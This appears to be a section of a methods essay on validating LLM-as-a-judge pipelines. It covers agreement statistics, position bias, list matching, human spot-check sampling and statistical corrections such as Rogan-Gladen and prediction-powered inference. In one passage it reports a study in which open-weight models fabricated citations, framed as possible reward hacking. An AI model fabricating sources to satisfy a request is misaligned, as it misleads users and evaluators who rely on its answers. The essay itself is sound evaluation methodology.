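The gap between the judges varied with the model that wrote the proposals, which complicates comparisons between models. It was 0.27 points for Llama's proposals and 0.81 for Sonnet's. Opus may favour Sonnet, which comes from the same company, or GPT-5.4 may score Sonnet too harshly, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

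### A study of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. In one set, MT-Bench, people had read two answers to the same question and chosen the better one or called it a tie. The judges' raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points lower than its raw agreement.

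Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap that large. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, since there are three possible verdicts. At that rate, the formula above gives a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.78 for 79% to 85% agreement. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them. The formula also implies that two raters agree by chance least often when they use all the labels equally and most often when nearly every item gets the same label, whereas the researchers write that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

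*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found a similar gap among human raters on MT-Bench, who agreed with each other 82.7% of the time but had an alpha of 0.478. A judge with a kappa of 0.48 on this test may therefore be about as good as a person, even though that score sounds poor.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels show which answer is objectively correct.

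Even a single test can mix items that a judge handles well with items it handles badly. Artstein illustrates this with an invented study in which two people sort 100 questions and 100 statements. Some of the questions and some of the statements are really offers, such as "Would you like some tea?" Alpha is only 0.06 for the questions and 0.19 for the statements, so the raters can hardly recognise an offer. Yet alpha for all 200 together is 0.70, because both raters can tell a question from a statement.

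Overall agreement could also be misleading when a list mixes items given in the task prompt with new ones. Suppose outputs satisfy nearly all the given items and few of the new ones. A judge that passed most items it recognised from the prompt and failed most others would agree well with people overall, even if it couldn't tell a satisfied new item from a violated one. Agreement should therefore be calculated separately for given and new items.

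### Repeatable but wrong

Repeatability is whether a judge gives the same verdict each time it judges an item. It is much easier to test than correctness because it requires no human labels, so evaluators may be tempted to report it alone.

Norman and colleagues found two judges that were extremely repeatable but had a strong position bias. They measured repeatability with alpha across several runs. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would choose the first answer half the time, and calculated how far the judge's actual rate was from 50%.

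| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.4 points |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of all the judges tested and had the strongest position bias. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs, and its kappa was only 0.29. Repeating its verdicts would never reveal this, because the bias repeats too. Kimi was less consistent from run to run but hardly affected by order. (The researchers switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so these models might do better in ordinary use.)

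A verifier that checks one item at a time doesn't choose between two answers, so it can't have this exact bias. But it can have other stable faults, such as always accepting two small rooms as four. Kruthof's judges were also consistent, yet they disagreed with each other. When they scored 49 proposals a second time, 47 got exactly the same score, so random variation can't explain the half-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.4.

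Making a judge more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models decide whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Over three runs, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers then switched off sampling, the random element in how a model picks its next word, so that each judge would always give the same verdict. Balanced accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen3 and fell by less than a point for the other two. These changes are no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they look more like no effect than the loss of performance the researchers describe.

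A judge that gives different verdicts on the same item must be wrong some of the time, assuming the item has one right verdict. A repeatability test can therefore rule a judge out, but it can't show that the judge is good.

### Comparing two lists

Kappa requires two raters to label the same items, so it works for verifiers but not for extractors, because two people who list the constraints in the same text write different lists. Kappa also requires the number of items that both raters left out. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) points out that this number is usually undefined when people mark phrases in a text. In the workshop reasoning, for example, there is no way to count the non-constraints that two readers both left out.

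The usual solution is to match the lists first and then count. Let $E$ be the extractor's list, $H$ a person's list and $m$ the number of matched pairs. Precision is the share of the extractor's items that have a match, recall is the share of the person's items that have one, and F1 combines the two with the same formula as VeriScore:

$$P = \frac{m}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|E|+|H|}.$$

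Suppose a person lists the nine workshop items. An extractor finds eight of them, misses the item about the four small rooms, and adds two that aren't on the list: the abandoned dinner and the remark about people coming by train. Its precision is 8 out of 10 (80%), its recall is 8 out of 9 (89%), and its F1 is 84%.

F1 doesn't depend on which list is the standard, because swapping the lists only swaps precision and recall, so it can also measure agreement between two people. Hripcsak and Rothschild show that kappa approaches F1 as the number of items that neither rater marked grows. The comparison between Kruthof's programs and judge is close to this limit. Treating their flags as two lists with ten items in common gives an F1 of 0.15, about the same as kappa.

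F1 can hide the same weakness as a pooled kappa. An extractor that returned the five workshop items given in the request and only one of the other four would have perfect precision and an F1 of 80%, but its recall on the other four would be 25%. If the aim is to find what the model added, recall on those four items is the figure to report.

Granularity is a harder problem. Suppose the extractor returns all nine items and a second person writes down the same content in six. The person combines the length, the number of people and the finishing time into one item, and the budget and the reserve into another. Nothing is missing from either list, but the score depends on the matching rule:

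| Matching rule | Result | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only items with the same content match | 4 pairs | 53% |
| Overlapping items match, but each only once | 6 pairs | 80% |
| Several small items can match one large item | Everything on both lists matches | 100% |

The last rule fits this case best, but it should require the large item to state everything in the small ones. Otherwise, a vague item such as "the workshop is well organised" could match half the list.

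Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, tested a method that matches two lists of claims one-to-one, using claims from comments on news articles. A judge scores the similarity of every possible pair, and an algorithm finds the matching with the highest total score. Claims left over on the longer list score zero, which penalises both missing and extra claims.

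This penalty had a large effect on the results. With Phi-4 as the judge, GPT-4o mini ranked first of four extractors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked last. When the researchers told the extractors how many claims to return, the order reversed, with Sonnet scoring 67 out of 100 and GPT-4o mini 51. GPT-4o mini had done well at first mostly because it wrote short lists. The effect of list length on such scores is not specific to these old models.

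The human lists also differed greatly from one another. On 120 comments with about three claims each, two people's lists differed in length by 2.07 claims on average. Their similarity score was 47.7, slightly below GPT-4o mini's score of 49 against the human lists. That comparison favoured the model, though, because its list was scored against whichever person's list was closer.

### When people disagree

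The researchers then found that one of the nine annotators had misunderstood parts of the task. Without that annotator's lists, agreement between people rose to 51.8, above GPT-4o mini's 49.8. This kind of disagreement is an error that better instructions can fix.

Differences in strictness are harder to resolve. For one set of 55 proposals, Kruthof's three raters flagged 31, 46 and 86 violations, although they had the same instructions and Kruthof had written constraints that could be checked from the text. A judge that matched the first rater would look far too lenient to the third. The judge's sensitivity of 17% is therefore measured against the middle of three quite different opinions. Stricter raters would probably have found more violations for the judge to miss.

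Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared experts and crowd workers who had rated summaries from 1 to 5. Alpha among the experts was 0.80 for factual consistency but only 0.40 for relevance. Alpha between experts and crowd workers was at most 0.25 on any measure. A judge can't agree well with both groups, so someone has to decide whose standard it should follow.

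People can disagree even about short factual extractions. In *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction*, by Work, Bentley and Schlegel, three reviewers checked 72 pieces of data that a language model had taken from medical abstracts. Kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.204. The reviewers disagreed most about descriptions of the population studied, probably because they differed on how much detail a description needs. The rare-category problem could also have lowered kappa, which can be this low when reviewers accept most of the extractions and disagree about the few they reject. All three researchers are employed by companies that sell this kind of extraction software, but the result does not favor their product.

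Disagreement between human labelers limits what a test of a judge can establish. If two careful people agree on 80% of items, a judge that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be as good as the other person. A higher score might only mean that the judge shares that person's habits. Taking the majority label removes some individual mistakes, but it also turns a two-to-one split into a "correct" answer that looks as certain as a unanimous one. Reporting the judge's results separately for unanimous and split items is more informative.

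High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Artstein describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, because people who share a misreading will agree. When people disagree, the usual remedy is to revise the instructions and test again with new labels. For instance, if people can't agree whether the workshop's foyer counts as a small room, the instructions need to define a room before anyone can call the judge's verdict wrong.

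## How should people spot-check a pipeline and correct its results?

People usually spot-check a pipeline by reviewing a sample of its decisions, because labelling every item by hand would defeat the pipeline's purpose. A good sample shows which errors occur and how often, and people can sometimes use it to correct the pipeline's overall results.

### What each check can find

The easiest check is to take items from the extractor's list and see whether the source text supports them. This finds false positives but not omissions. To find omissions, someone has to read the whole source text and write their own list before looking at the extractor's.

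| What the reviewer does | Errors this can find | Errors this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compares listed items with the source text | Invented, distorted or irrelevant items | Omissions |
| Reads the whole source text and writes a list | Omissions | Wrong verdicts |
| Compares listed items with the task prompt | Prompt content that counts as new | Items the extractor invented |
| Compares listed items with the output | Wrong verdicts | Most extractor errors |

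Barali and Paudel used a quicker version of the second check on the reference lists for their padding experiment. Each of them counted the items in 40 documents, instead of writing them out, without seeing the lists. One person's counts matched the lists for 35 documents and the other's for 38. However, a count can also match when a list has one omission and one false positive.

To find repeated prompt content, reviewers need the whole task prompt and a form that asks whether each item is given, derived or new. If they also copy the prompt sentence that states a given item, other people can easily check the label. Reviewers should probably see the prompt only after they have compared the items with the source text. Otherwise, someone who has just read a request for a vegetarian lunch might think the reasoning mentions one when it doesn't.

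### Hiding the judge's verdict

People's judgements tend to move toward an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested for it in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* by having people correct a program's grammatical analysis of sentences. The corrected analyses stayed too close to the program's output, which made the program look more accurate than it was. They were also worse than analyses people made without the program's output.

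That experiment was about grammar, and seeing a language model's verdict could have a larger or smaller effect. But hiding the verdict takes almost no effort. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and that this biases reviewers toward agreeing with it, so its figures for the judge's accuracy are probably somewhat too high. A labelling form should also hide the judge's explanation, which may be more persuasive than the verdict.

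Sometimes reviewers need the judge's evidence, such as a passage in a long agent record that they would not find on their own. They can record one decision before seeing the evidence and another after. Comparing the two shows how often the evidence changed their minds.

### How many items to check

Suppose reviewers check 50 random items and find no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of this happening is $(1-e)^{50}$. The largest error rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

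$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

Finding no errors in a check of 50 items rules out error rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 5%. When a check finds no errors, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of items checked. The limit falls to 1.5% with 200 items, and it takes 299 to get below 1%. Finding one error among 50 items raises the limit to 9.1%.

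In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether models had answered or declined questions about made-up people, companies and stars. They labeled 200 of the responses themselves and agreed with the judge on all of them, so its error rate on that task is probably below 1.5%. But that result doesn't carry over to harder tasks. When the same model sorted answers about real subjects into correct, wrong and declined, it matched human labels on only 83% of 120 examples.

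The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when many items come from the same text. If each text contributes $k$ items and the correlation between errors in the same text is $r$, then $n$ items provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. With ten items per text and a correlation of 0.3, 50 items are worth about 14, and finding no errors would still allow an error rate of about 20%. It is better to check a few items from each of many texts.

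Rare categories need much larger samples. If 5% of items are violations, a random sample of 50 contains two or three on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. In Kruthof's test, only 30 proposals contained a violation and the judge caught 5 of them, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

### Random and stratified samples

In a random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the sample's percentages directly estimate those of the whole set. A sample stratified by verdict takes a chosen number of items from each verdict. This provides enough rare verdicts to study, but the sample's percentages then need reweighting to estimate those of the whole set.

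Suppose a judge has checked 2,000 items, passing 1,900 and flagging 100 as violations. Reviewers look at 50 of each. They confirm 40 of the 50 flags and find violations in two of the 50 passed items. Each flagged item in the sample stands for two items in the full set, and each passed item stands for 38. The estimated number of violations is therefore

$$40 \times 2 + 2 \times 38 = 156,$$

or 7.8% of the 2,000. Someone who forgot the weights would get very different results:

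| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a violation | 42% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 51% |
| Specificity | 83% | 99% |
| Agreement with reviewers | 88% | 95% |

The sensitivity changes most because the two missed violations in the sample represent 76 in the full set. The weighted figure is also very uncertain. Two errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate between 0.5% and 14%, or between 9 and 260 missed violations, so the sensitivity could be from about 24% to 90%. People who want to learn how much a judge misses should mostly label items that it passed.

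Stratified samples also make it easy to report accuracy for each verdict, so that a single average doesn't hide a weak one. Barali and Paudel both labelled 400 entries to test the program that sorted their extracted items. It was right for 98% of the entries it matched to a true item, 85% of those it classified as the wrong kind of item and 69% of those it classified as invented. Because of that last figure, they describe their counts of invented items as the least reliable.

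### A step that worked until the data changed

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, using four versions of the prompt. A language model extracted 40,840 citations from the answers, and a program looked each one up in several databases and marked it as real, fabricated or unverifiable. A judge with web search reviewed every citation the program had not confirmed, but the pipeline accepted the program's "real" verdicts without review.

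In an early check on 50 citations from a pilot, the program alone agreed with blind human labels only 46% of the time, partly because it can't distinguish a citation that doesn't exist from one that its databases don't cover. With the judge added, agreement was 96%. However, 44 of the citations were real, so a rule that called every citation real would have scored 88%. The other six were too few to show that the pipeline did better than this rule.

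Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from the main study, using a stratified sample and a form that showed none of the pipeline's evidence. After reweighting, the pipeline agreed with these labels 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything real. Its accuracy varied greatly between steps:

| Step | Citations checked | Pipeline was right |
|---|---|---|
| The judge changed the program's verdict to "real" | 45 | 96% |
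| The judge called the citation fabricated | 60 | 80% |
| The program called it real and nobody reviewed it | 20 | 60% |

In the pilot, an estimated 4.3% of the unreviewed step's verdicts were wrong, but on the new data, 8 of 20 were wrong. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but suggests that open models may more often attach a real identifier to a different work. The study plan only required Naboulsi to record an amendment if the error rate exceeded 8%. To correct the problem, Naboulsi also had the judge re-examine the 6,852 citations in this group that could affect the results. The judge classified 27% of them as fabricated.

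The correction mattered because the errors were not spread evenly between the prompts. A wrongly accepted citation could have changed the result for 26% of answers when the prompt asked for citations, but for only 15% when it asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The models were more likely to fabricate citations under the first prompt, and the correction raised the estimated difference from 13 to 28 percentage points.

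The labels have weaknesses too, because Naboulsi made all of them alone and each of the 20 labels for the unreviewed step stands for 443 citations. The pipeline's published 78% sensitivity to fabrications also appears to be unweighted (57 out of 73), so it may be wrong for the same reason as the 95% in the example above.

### Correcting the observed rate

If people know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true rate of violations from the rate it reports. Let $\theta$ be the true rate and $p$ the share of outputs that the judge flags. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of real violations that it flags, and $c$ its specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it clears. The judge flags some real violations and some acceptable outputs, so

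$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta).$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives $p + c - 1 = (s + c - 1)\,\theta$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for language-model judges.

Kruthof's judge flagged 7 of the 109 proposals that people also checked, with a sensitivity of 5/30 and a specificity of 77/79. The formula gives

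$$\theta = \frac{0.064 + 0.975 - 1}{0.167 + 0.975 - 1} = \frac{0.0389}{0.1413} \approx 27.5\%.$$

People found violations in 30 of the 109 proposals, which is also 27.5%. The two figures had to match, so their agreement isn't evidence that the correction works. All three inputs to the formula came from the same table of 109 proposals, and the formula simply recovers the total from the human labels.

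The correction is only useful on new outputs that people haven't labelled. With this judge it would be very unstable, because the denominator is 0.14 and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by seven. Suppose the judge scores another 109 proposals with the same true rate of violations. By chance alone, it could easily flag anywhere from 2 to 12:

| Proposals flagged | Corrected rate |
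|---|---|
| 2 | −4.9% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 7 | 27.5% |
| 9 | 40.5% |
| 12 | 60.0% |

Scoring more proposals would help only up to a point, because the two error rates are uncertain too. If people used $m_1$ violations and $m_0$ acceptable outputs to measure them, and the judge scores $n$ new outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 c(1-c)}{m_0}\right].$$

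Collecting more judge verdicts shrinks only the first term. With $m_1 = 30$ and $m_0 = 79$, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would still be about 16 percentage points even with unlimited verdicts. Labelling 109 new proposals by hand would give a standard error of about 4 points.

A better judge makes the correction much more useful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94, so the correction divides by 0.84 and barely magnifies errors. The paper's confidence intervals also include the uncertainty in both rates. The correction still assumes that these rates, measured on 164 pairs, are constant across 65,704 pairs.

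Small samples can produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction also fails if a judge flags nothing, since the numerator is then zero or negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. According to the same study, the error rates and the observed rate must refer to the same unit, so a judge's sensitivity for single constraints can't be used to correct the share of whole plans that contain a violation.

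Correcting the overall rate doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the study of recommenders, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 4 points too low. Anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example as training rewards, still has all 24 errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts is prediction-powered inference. It measures the judge's average error on a labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall rate. Let $\hat p$ be the rate at which the judge flags unlabelled items, $\hat p_L$ its rate on the labelled sample and $\hat h_L$ the rate that people find there. The estimate is

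$$\hat\theta = \hat p - (\hat p_L - \hat h_L).$$

Suppose a judge flags 10% of 2,000 items. In a separate random sample of 200 items, it flags 9%, but people checking the same 200 find violations in 14%. The judge's rate on the sample is 5 points too low, so adding 5 points to the original 10% gives a corrected estimate of 15% for the 2,000 items.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves:

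$$\hat\theta = \hat h_L + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_L).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, with its estimate of 15% in the example, while $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge and gives the human figure of 14%. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction, by contrast, magnifies the errors of a bad judge.

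Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated 10% of the human choices as known and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval |
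|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals cover most of the range from 0% to 100%, so they are almost useless. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but in several cases they never contained the true rate. PPI++ is clearly the best of the three here, but the judges' labels may not have narrowed its intervals at all, because each comparison had 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points.

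Judge verdicts can't replace many human labels unless the judge is good. With a judge like Kruthof's, 109 human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts would be about as informative as 117 human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference can also correct for omissions and repeated prompt content if people label whole texts instead of only the items the extractor listed. Suppose an extractor counts an average of 4.0 new items per text across all texts. On a random sample of 50 texts it counts 4.2, but people who read the texts and the task prompts find 3.1. The corrected average is 4.0 − (4.2 − 3.1) = 2.9. People couldn't make this correction by labelling only the listed items, because their labels would also miss the items the extractor omitted.

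### Comparing two models

A judge's error rates may differ between subject models, which makes it risky to measure them on one model and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a striking example with answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

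| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse and produced an interval that clearly excluded the true value. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when they are poor or differ greatly between models.

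Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels for each model, on a random sample of the outputs under study rather than on outputs that reviewers picked because they looked interesting. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluations assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, and extends the method to plans that do.

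### Can the judge replace a person?

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares the judge with individual people instead of estimating a rate. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, ideally 50 to 100 of them, and works like this:

1. Leave out one person, say Anna.
2. For each item, see whether the judge or Anna agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
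3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance from Anna's share, because the judge is cheaper, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. If Anna's share is 0.95, an allowance of 0.1 lowers it to 0.85. A judge with a share of 0.90 would then score higher than Anna, provided there are enough items for the difference to be significant.

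The test has the advantage of not treating any one person's labels as the truth, but it can be too easy to pass when violations are rare. Suppose all the people agree and 6% of the items are violations. A judge that never flags anything ties with Anna on the other 94%, so its share is 0.94 and Anna's is 1. With an allowance of 0.1, this useless judge passes if the sample is large enough. Running the test on a sample with many more violations would prevent this.

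### When reviewers change their minds

All these methods treat human labels as a fixed standard, but people may still be working out what they want as they label. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners grade outputs with a tool that helps people build automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. The study was too small to show how common this is.

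A reviewer of the workshop plans might count a foyer as a small room in the first few plans, then see a plan with four foyers and decide that a room needs a door. The early labels would then follow a different rule from the later ones. If the reviewer read one model's plans first, the change in rule would also look like a difference between models.

Reviewers can settle most of these questions on a practice batch, write down the rules and then label the real sample. Naboulsi's rules, for instance, count a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Mixing the models' outputs in random order keeps any later change in how reviewers label from affecting one model more than another. Reviewers can also relabel some early items at the end, without seeing their first answers. If many labels change, they need to go back over the whole sample.

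### When to repeat a check

A spot-check applies to one judge, one judge prompt and one kind of data. People should repeat it when they change the judge model, its prompt or the tools it can use. They should also repeat it for a new subject model or a new kind of task, because the step that failed in Naboulsi's study had stayed the same while the models and their citations changed.

The judge can also change during a run. Naboulsi's judge labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the last 7,980, although the mix of models and questions hardly varied. The judge searched less in the middle period, but the fabrication rate stayed high after its searching returned to normal. The verdicts had no timestamps, so Naboulsi inferred their sequence from the order of the output file. When the judge later reviewed 500 of the same citations with identical prompts,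 about one verdict in six changed.

Having the judge rescore a fixed set of labelled items at regular intervals would reveal a change in the judge early. It can't reveal a change in the data, because the items stay the same. To detect that, people need to label a few items from each new batch, with extra labels for verdicts the pipeline normally accepts without review.
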